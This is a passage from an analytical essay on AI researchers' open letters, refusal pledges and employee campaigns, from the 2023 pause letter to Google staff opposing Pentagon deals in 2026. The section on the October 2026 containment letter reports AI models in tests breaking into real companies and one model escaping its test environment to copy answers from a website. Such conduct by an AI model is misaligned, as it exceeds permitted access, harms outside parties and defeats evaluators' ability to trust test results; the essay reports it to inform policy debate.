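Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked people who had signed a call for a pause whether they had expected or wanted one. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signers at MIT, sending 143 emails in total. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%, and interviewed 21 of the signers. People who had no time for an interview could fill in one of two online forms.

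Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer had really expected one. Several disagreed with the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said that you weigh up such a document, and that on average he agreed with its sentiment.

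The signatories thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and he believed they had slowed down a little, though he admitted nobody could know. Others hoped to influence governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Nearly everyone hoped to improve the public's understanding of AI, and Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, said he would be content with that even if the moratorium failed.

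They worried mostly about harms that had already begun or seemed close, such as misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots, badly paid data labelling and the growing power of a few companies. A minority worried most about extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

The study is a course paper without peer review, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that the sample is tiny and biased. It includes only signers who answered an email, and those with reservations may have been more eager than others to explain themselves. The cited interviews date almost entirely from late April and May, when it was clear that no lab was pausing, and some people may have remembered their hopes as lower than they had been. The interviewees approved how the paper represented them, which protects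 against misquotation but would also have let them make their reasons sound better.

Even so, people rarely invent disagreements with a text that carries their name. The paper is good evidence that some experts sign letters whose main demand they reject, but weak evidence of how many do. A reader of the list cannot tell Vardi's views from Koppel's, so a signature is an even poorer guide to the signer's beliefs than the ease of signing would suggest.

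### The extinction statement, 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May, two months after the pause letter. David Krueger had suggested a single sentence so that more people could agree to it. The signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of a similar scale, but they did not say who should mitigate the risk or how.

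More than 100 professors of AI signed the statement, among them Bengio and Hinton. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed; they headed the companies that the pause letter had asked to stop. The organisers wrote that experts still found it difficult to speak about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make this easier. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, replied that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". Signing did not require labs to change their plans, and none did so because of the statement.

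A one-sentence statement can attract people who would not sign a long letter, partly because each added claim gives people another reason not to sign. Suppose a letter makes six claims and 80% of researchers accept each one, independently of the others. Only about 26% would accept all six, while 80% would accept a letter that made one claim. The true gap is smaller because opinions about AI tend to be correlated. Struckman and Kupiec also found that many people sign without accepting everything. But chief executives are likely to be stricter about this than professors because they have lawyers and shareholders to consider.

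The pause letter gave critics many details to attack, including the six months, the choice of GPT-4 as the limit and the long list of demands, but it also gave the public a date on which to check whether the labs had complied. The short statement allows no such check, because nobody can determine whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI has become a global priority. It was better at showing that the fear was not confined to outsiders. After May 2023 a politician could point out that the developers themselves had signed it, but could not cite it in favour of any particular law, since Altman and Bengio had both signed it while disagreeing about what should follow.

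### The superintelligence statement, 2025

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called on governments to agree on enforceable "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out that the signatories did not specify the red lines. The chief executives of the three companies did not sign.

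A month later FLI published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would remain in force until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported developing it. The statement is not addressed to anyone, though only governments could impose such a prohibition.

The Decoder counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures who had signed the letter at its release. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. FLI now lists 134,015 signatories, more than four times as many as for the pause letter, although most of the additional people cannot claim expertise in AI. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, as did religious leaders, politicians from left and right, the former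 US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

The statement is less firm than it looks. Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense". It sets no threshold for scientific agreement or public support and doesn't specify who would measure them. People could therefore sign it as a permanent ban if they believe superintelligence can never be safe, or as a short delay if they expect the safety problem to be solved in five years. A lab could also train its next model without breaching the prohibition, as long as that model was not superintelligent, whereas the pause letter applied to the next large training run.

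No government has imposed the prohibition, and the labs have kept building more capable systems. A year after the statement, the researchers complained most urgently about systems that already existed.

### The containment letter, October 2026

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first of several similar incidents to be disclosed. *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom, describes the others. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies, because a testing partner's environment was accidentally still connected to the internet. Meta's Muse Spark broke into another company after a similar mistake. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of its test environment and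 copied the answers from a public website.

On 13 October a group of scientists responded with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They made three recommendations, which are more technical than anything in the earlier letters:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt containment systems that they can be highly confident in. At first they should disconnect such models from the internet by default, which engineers call air-gapping.
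- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models access to the outside world. The body should also record failures of containment.
- Organisations must report such failures to the body, which should eventually make them public.

In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, BetaKit (2026) reports that the University of Toronto professor David Lie said the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and computer security. The list of signers reflects this, since many of them, such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh, study security and are not known for warnings about superintelligence. Thomas Dietterich, the critic of the AI Impacts surveys, also signed. The list had 420 names on the day of release, 463 from 34 countries when dpa-AFX reported on it, and 499 by 19 October.

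It probably helped that nobody had to accept a theory of AI risk to sign. The drafters wrote that one could read the incidents as evidence that alignment matters, or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", and they asked for work on both alignment and cybersecurity. LeCun did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. Someone with that view could consistently have signed this letter, but hardly the extinction statement.

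The demand for air-gapping makes sense for testing, because Anthropic's three break-ins could not have happened on machines without an internet connection. It makes less sense for models in everyday use. Companies sell access to their best models over the internet, and many of these models can now find and exploit weaknesses in software. Read strictly, the first recommendation would take those models off the market. The drafters presumably did not intend this, but they did not define "cyber-capable" and gave no date or test for the end of the initial period, so a lab could claim to comply while changing very little.

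The scientists had asked for an organisation that sets standards and keeps a register, and they did not mention any power to license models or fine companies, but BetaKit's headline called the proposed body an "international AI regulator". As with the pause letter, much of the audience will have learned of a simpler demand than the one the experts signed.

It is too early to judge the letter's results, and two official statements that might look like responses came before it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, proposed an international "technology stability board" in September. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days before the letter's release that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The scientists have some access to governments. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* lists among the signers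 the two co-leaders of the research programme at Canada's AI safety institute and a member of the prime minister's AI advisory council.

### Whose interests, and whose authority

Critics of the extinction statement asked why the heads of AI companies would warn about their own products. Some, like Andrew Ng, suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Others saw the warnings as advertising. Timnit Gebru, who researches the social harms of AI, objected that the people raising the alarm had themselves put billions of dollars into the companies.

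The objection is strongest against the chief executives, who could have done more than sign. It doesn't explain why over 100 professors signed, since most of them had no company to protect. The pause letter raises a different suspicion, because a halt to systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while its competitors caught up, and Musk was about to become a competitor. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that his foundation was also a major donor to FLI. But Bengio and Russell had no such stake, and they had helped with the text. Many signers of the October 2026 letter also have a modest interest, because they do the kind of containment research for which they want more support.

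Another objection is that a letter is an appeal to authority. Readers learn that Hinton is worried but may not learn why, and they could as easily follow LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and disagrees with him. The list of signatories is also a misleading sample, because it leaves out everyone who read the draft and declined to sign. Surveys are a better guide to what researchers think, despite their low response rates.

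Defenders can reply that most people have to rely on experts about technical subjects, and that a letter at least shows them the concern is not a fringe one. This argument is reasonable but limited. It is strongest when the signers' expertise matches the claim, as when professors of computer security recommend disconnecting a dangerous program. It is weak for the probability of human extinction, which nobody has a track record of estimating. The signers' personal risk also matters. A tenured professor who signs a sixth letter adds little to what the first five showed, whereas lab employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 or Pacing the Frontier in 2026 were backing demands that affected their own employers, and they could draw on knowledge that outsiders lacked.

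### Distraction from present harms

The pause letter cited research to support its first sentence, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) by Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. That paper warned about biased training data, energy use and the human tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. Reuters reported on 31 March that four experts had objected to how the letter used their work.

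Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, published a reply the same day. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought FLI had buried these under fearmongering about imaginary "powerful digital minds" that ignored harms companies were already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, the mass use of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and accept responsibility for what their systems produce, rather than wait for a hypothetical machine.

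FLI answered that it took these harms seriously, had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them, and considered the two concerns "not mutually exclusive". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, defended the extinction statement similarly, saying that societies can manage several risks at once. Both replies are logically true, but the concerns can still compete in practice because people have limited attention. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has less space for a story about data labellers in Kenya.

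Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of existential risk from AI distract the public from its immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Participants read news headlines, some presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, some describing its immediate effects on society and others stressing its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The results were published in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

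Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the distraction objection as a claim about public opinion. All groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Consistent with this, many signers of the pause letter told Struckman and Kupiec that they had used the letter, which warned of losing control of civilisation, to draw attention to fraud and unemployment.

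The experiments are large and well designed, so they are strong evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. But they measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines, and years of such coverage could have a different effect. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors were also worried about regulators and researchers, who can be equally concerned about two problems but have the time and budget to act on only one.

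## Pledges to refuse certain kinds of work

In 2018, Elon Musk signed a pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. If he ever did, anyone could point out that he had broken his word. The pause letter he signed later only called for labs to stop, so he broke no promise by announcing xAI soon afterward.

Unlike signers of an open letter, signers of a refusal pledge have to say which work they will refuse and for how long, and someone has to be able to notice a breach. AI researchers' pledges on weapons, facial recognition and protein design differ widely on these points.

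### The boycott of KAIST, 2018

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre for AI and national defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that the centre was working on armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST in early March what the centre would do, according to CGTN's *AI experts call for boycotting S. Korea university on developing ‘killer robots’*. He did not get the assurances he wanted, and organised a boycott.

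In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) announced that they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST". They would not visit the university, host its staff or contribute to its research projects until Shin gave assurances that a centre at KAIST would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The 57 signatories came from 30 countries and included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, but none were from South Korea.

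The researchers planned to release the letter on 4 April. KAIST responded within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Shin denied any intention of developing killer robots and ruled out, in the letter's exact words, research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (The Engineer, *AI and robotics researchers call off boycott of KAIST*). Walsh at first said some questions remained open, but he called off the boycott on 9 April (Times Higher Education, *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018).

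The boycott ended within a week mainly because the signers had asked one person for something he could give in a sentence. They also had unusually strong leverage, because a research university depends on its contacts abroad and could hardly replace dozens of prominent AI professors, while most signers probably had few projects with KAIST to lose.

It is less clear what the signatories won. Shin said that KAIST had never planned to build autonomous weapons, so he may have conceded nothing. He did not have to close the centre, end the partnership with Hanwha or let anybody inspect the work. The letter also did not define meaningful human control, and some people would say a soldier has control even if a machine picks the targets and the soldier has two seconds to approve each one. But Shin's statement did constrain him a little, since colleagues and students could quote it if the centre built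 autonomous weapons.

### The pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, 2018

Three months later the Future of Life Institute presented a much broader pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. Signers of the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade ...", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Many of them had already signed letters asking the United Nations to act on such weapons, but DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) noted that this was the first time they had made a personal promise.

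On the day of the launch, the Future of Life Institute counted over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries as signatories. Google DeepMind and University College London had signed as institutions, and Musk, Demis Hassabis, Bengio, Russell and Walsh as individuals. Google had announced weeks earlier that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

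The pledge has no end date, and nobody monitors it. Monitoring would be difficult because the word "support" covers so much. A researcher who publishes a better way of recognising objects in images may well help someone build an autonomous drone. The signers surely did not mean to give up computer vision, so in practice the pledge binds only people who work close to a weapon, and few of them are likely to have signed. The physicists who refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative worded their pledge better. They named a funder, so anybody with a list of grants could have checked whether they kept it.

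Most signers of the weapons pledge probably never considered building weapons, so they gave up little by signing, and the fact that they have not built any is almost no evidence that the pledge changed their behavior. The pledge could matter more to a company such as Google DeepMind, whose owner might one day want weapons contracts. In February 2025, Google dropped its own promise not to develop AI for weapons. This did not breach the pledge, which covers a narrower class of weapons, but it suggests that a company's promise may not last long once its market changes.

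The signers presented their pledge as a stopgap until governments agreed on laws. Government experts had begun formal UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2017, under a convention on inhumane conventional weapons, and 22 countries supported a ban by April 2018. The talks had produced no treaty by the end of 2025. Under a 2023 mandate, the experts are drafting elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026. They decide by consensus, so a single country that wants autonomous weapons can block an agreement.

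### The Safe Face Pledge, 2018–2021

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, had found that commercial facial analysis software was wrong about dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time. In December 2018 her organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, and a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school launched the Safe Face Pledge. The pledge bound companies, while individual researchers such as Russell and Walsh could join only as "champions" who supported the text.

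Companies that signed the pledge promised not to sell facial analysis for finding or identifying targets where lethal force might be used. They also promised not to sell it to police for enforcing criminal law unless a legislature had publicly considered the harms and authorised the use, and not to knowingly sell governments anything hidden from public scrutiny. They had to write these limits into their contracts, check what customers did with the software and, within six months of signing, publish a statement on how they were complying.

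The duty to publish a statement preceded a similar recommendation for AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined the promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and found that nobody had created a way to monitor them. More than two years later, outsiders still could not tell from public information what many companies had done. One of the paper's recommendations is that companies report on their actions six months after making a commitment.

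Buolamwini urged eight large organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Google, to sign the Safe Face Pledge, but the three companies that had signed at its launch, Robbie.AI, Yoti and Simprints, were much smaller. Yoti verifies people's identities, and Simprints supplies biometric tools for development projects in Africa and South Asia, so neither had much police business to lose. Amazon was selling its Rekognition software to police departments at the time. The pledge was specific enough to cost such a company money, which is probably why the companies that mattered most did not sign.

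Another problem, the law professor Ryan Calo argued in Stanford CIS's *Privacy groups urge tech firms to sign Safe Face Pledge*, was that if some companies refused to sell to the police, others would step in unless there was broad regulation. The two labs in the payoff table face the same problem, except that in police sales the rival gains a customer at once. Calo also thought it odd to ask companies to withhold tools from government agencies that the public ought to be able to oversee itself.

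In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police. According to VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition. What about Amazon and Microsoft?*, the Algorithmic Justice League was still asking companies to sign the pledge that month. Under public pressure, the three companies had done part of what Buolamwini wanted, but they had not accepted her rules on contracts and reporting.

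The organisers closed the Safe Face Pledge in February 2021 and gave no reason on its website. Poor take-up by large companies is the most likely explanation. Buolamwini had also been saying that "we cannot rely on self-regulation", as Consumer Reports quoted her, and she may not have wanted to maintain a voluntary pledge that companies could cite as an alternative to legislation.

### The protein designers' commitments, 2024

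Protein designers use AI to invent proteins that do not exist in nature, for uses such as vaccines. The same tools might help somebody design a toxin. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on this risk that led to ten voluntary commitments, published in March 2024.

The signers promised to avoid research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of our technologies", according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. They also promised to evaluate the risks of their AI models, to meet regularly and securely to review what the technology could do, and to report worrying research practices. Their most concrete promise was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

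More than 170 research team leaders had signed the commitments by the end of the year, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. They included the institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize that October, and Frances Arnold, who had won one earlier. Yann LeCun also signed, according to The Decoder. Signing was consistent with his views because the commitments concern people who misuse a tool and do not assume that AI might escape human control. Signers spoke for themselves, not for their universities.

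*Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, criticized the commitments as long on principles and relatively short on concrete actions. The criticism is fair for most of the ten, because a scientist can always believe that a project will do more good than harm, and no outside body checks. But the promise about DNA can be checked against a laboratory's invoices.

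The promise also targets the right step, because a computer file describing a toxin harms nobody until somebody makes the protein, which normally requires DNA that encodes it. When the scientists signed, no government required suppliers to screen orders, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. Those that did had to pay experts to examine suspicious orders, which put them at a disadvantage against cheaper rivals. Customers who insist on screening reduce that disadvantage. But a terrorist would not have signed, and many signers could probably keep their usual supplier, because the members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, already screened voluntarily and held most of the world market.

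Screening was also easy to get around. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a test that Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in May 2024. They ordered pieces of DNA from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, disguised so that no piece matched a regulated pathogen. Of 38 companies, 36 were willing to supply them. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium, which replied that the test was misleading because its members knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT. This is a reasonable defence of how the companies judged their customers, but it means that a determined person inside a respected laboratory might have obtained the DNA. The pledge therefore depends on the good faith of such laboratories.

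The signers could not solve this by choosing their suppliers carefully. A 2024 White House policy would have made screening a condition of federal research funding, much as the NIH had used its control of grants to enforce its rules on recombinant DNA. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* reports on a January 2025 meeting where scientists built on the commitments and recommended further actions to researchers, policy experts and funders. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes an open letter urging Congress to make screening mandatory, and argues that a rule without audits or penalties would be little better than voluntary guidance.

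### Whether a promise changes conduct

Nobody seems to have compared how signers of these pledges acted afterwards with how similar researchers who had not signed acted. Even that comparison would mislead, because people who already dislike weapons work are more likely to sign. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who makes a promise, but they have involved much easier choices than whether to refuse work.

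In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of ethics of the ACM, the largest professional society for computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas at work, and told some of them to consider the code when deciding what to do. The code had no detectable effect on their answers, but if about half the participants were told to consider it, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points on any one dilemma. The participants also read the code without signing it, and it was not about a particular kind of work that they had decided to refuse.

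Oaths did better in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), a study by Zickfeld and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In the study, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could earn more by evading a tax. Most first took one of 21 oaths to be honest, and a control group took none. Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect. Experts had proposed and selected the oaths but failed to predict which would work best.

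The study is large enough to show that a promise can change behaviour when real money is at stake, and that the wording matters a great deal. The findings apply only partly to AI researchers. The players took their oath just before the game and stood to lose small sums, whereas a researcher may have to turn down a well-paid job years after signing. The researcher then has a much stronger motive to find an excuse, and "I will not support autonomous weapons" leaves more room for one than a promise to report one's income honestly. But the players were anonymous, so researchers who sign under their own names in front of colleagues may feel more bound, at least as long as those colleagues remember the pledge.

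### What researchers say they would refuse

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a survey of 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military uses, and least to logistics software. This fits the KAIST boycott, whose organiser openly supported using robots to clear minefields. However, disapproving of a project is easier than refusing a salary to work on it, and the survey took place in 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine led many people to think differently about military technology.

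The signers of the 2025 superintelligence statement did not promise to refuse any work themselves, and a pledge not to build superintelligence would be harder to write than one about weapons. A researcher can decline to work at a weapons laboratory, but superintelligence might emerge from the same training runs that produce better chatbots and coding tools. An engineer would then have to decide when ordinary work had become work the pledge forbids.

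The engineer's refusal would also achieve little if a colleague took over the work. A conditional pledge could reduce this problem. For example, researchers might promise to stop working on systems above a stated level of capability once half of the technical staff at every frontier lab had made the same promise. Signers would lose no pay until enough others had joined, and no lab would lose its researchers while its rivals kept theirs. But an employer might still punish people for signing, and someone independent would have to count the signatures in secret and measure the systems' capability.

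## Employee campaigns over military contracts

Engineers who already build a company's products have more leverage than most signers of a refusal pledge, because the company loses money when they stop working. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield reviewed six years of campaigns by people who work on AI. He attributed their successes to a shared culture, which helped campaigners agree on demands, and to employers' competition for scarce AI talent, which gave staff unusual bargaining power. Google is a good test of this explanation because its employees campaigned over military contracts in 2018 and again in 2026.

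### Project Maven, 2018

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google joined that September, and its software learned to recognise objects such as vehicles in the footage and flagged them for an analyst. Google called this a non-offensive use. Most of its employees did not know about the contract until early 2018.

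Staff then wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. Google's assurance did not satisfy them, since the military could use the software however it liked after delivery. About 3,100 employees had signed when the New York Times published the letter in April. By mid-May about 4,000 had signed, nearly 5% of the 85,000 people then working for Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned.

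A much smaller group used its scarce skills as leverage more directly. Bloomberg's *Google Engineers Refused to Build Security Tool to Win Military Contracts* (2018) reported that nine engineers in the cloud business refused to build an air gap, which would have kept a government customer's data physically separate from other customers' data. Google needed the feature to compete for the most sensitive contracts, and it postponed the work.

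On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in March 2019. Google gave up little immediate income, since managers had valued the contract at $9 million. However, leaked emails showed that some of them hoped income would eventually reach $250 million a year.

The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. Palantir's Maven system now helps military staff identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The campaign therefore changed what Google sold but probably did little to restrict the Pentagon's purchases. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Maven, has questioned whether the rush to deploy AI is now crowding out rigorous testing.

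### Google's AI principles and their revision

A week after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. These included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

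This was less than the employees had asked for. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software like Maven's was to analyse video, not to injure anyone. But the principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it may have given up less than it seemed.

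Google had made the promise on its own, so it could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. He later told an interviewer that the principles had not changed, because the fundamental requirement had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) replied that people commit to principles in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of them later.

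Turner is right that the change matters. An employee can show that a weapons contract breaks a ban on weapons, but can hardly prove that managers weighed benefits and harms wrongly. Hassabis argues, with some force, that bright lines drawn years ahead will probably be in the wrong places. That could justify revising the ban on weapons, but it is a weaker reason for having no ban.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

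Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these limits and accept "all lawful use", and threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

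Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. The Decoder initially reported nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. By 10 March the total had reached nearly 900, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, a tactic that could work only while nobody knew where the others stood.

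This was a sensible diagnosis of a collective action problem, but the employees could reveal only their own intentions, not those of the executives who would sign the contracts. On 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI claimed the deal protected the same red lines, though some analysts saw wide loopholes in the wording.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth carried out the government's threat on 3 March by formally designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered the removal of the company's products within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon also barred contractors from using them in its work. Anthropic sued, and within hours more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court. They signed in a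 personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*.

The courts have since split. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation because the relevant law covers sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic had merely enforced the limits in its contract in good faith. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that the court also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)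 reported that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating it, whatever the motive.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but not out of the rest of the federal government. The employees' brief may have helped Anthropic's reputation more than its legal case, since both courts had to decide what Congress meant by a supply-chain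 risk.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after federal agents killed two people in the United States. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration authorities. Later he wanted it to refuse any military deal that did not limit autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, because a few people who are hard to replace drive the work on advanced AI. He thought ten of those people, or even one, might have enough bargaining power. He settled on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of its Gemini models, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

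Turner and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed the red lines. The New York Times reported only that more than 100 people had signed, possibly because it had seen an earlier version. The petition was meant to show Dean that colleagues would support him. Turner also encouraged Dean to sign the amicus brief for Anthropic, and Dean signed it.

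Turner then spent his holiday writing a 25-page alternative to an "all lawful use" contract. It had two main rules:

- Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless people had appropriate control over each attack. A neutral auditor would check this. Missile defence and logistics were exempt.
- The military could not use the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence about individuals who were not already subjects of an investigation.

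The chief scientist would appoint a seven-person review body to advise on contracts. Turner gave two of the seats to the cloud business and limited any delay to ten days, hoping to reduce objections from people who wanted to sell. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose having done so in a yearly report to all AI employees. The disclosure requirement was a good answer to the main weakness of the 2018 principles, because it would have made it harder for managers to abandon the rules quietly.

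Dean had lunch with Turner on 17 March but did not take up his suggestion to lead the review body. In April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They never gave him an assessment, and some of their junior colleagues told him a review would take months. A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian report on his departure.

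In late April about 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge, as ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported. Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon anyway, and Turner found out late at night from a group chat. He left on 9 June without another job lined up and published his account on 15 July. Several others also resigned publicly over the deal.

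Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to leave. Because the contract contains no binding limits, he infers that Dean made no such threat. The inference is weak, since Google might have ignored the threat or preferred losing Dean to angering the government. Dean did leave in August to found a company, but he has not publicly connected his departure to the Pentagon. Turner credits him as the only Google executive who publicly took a stand.

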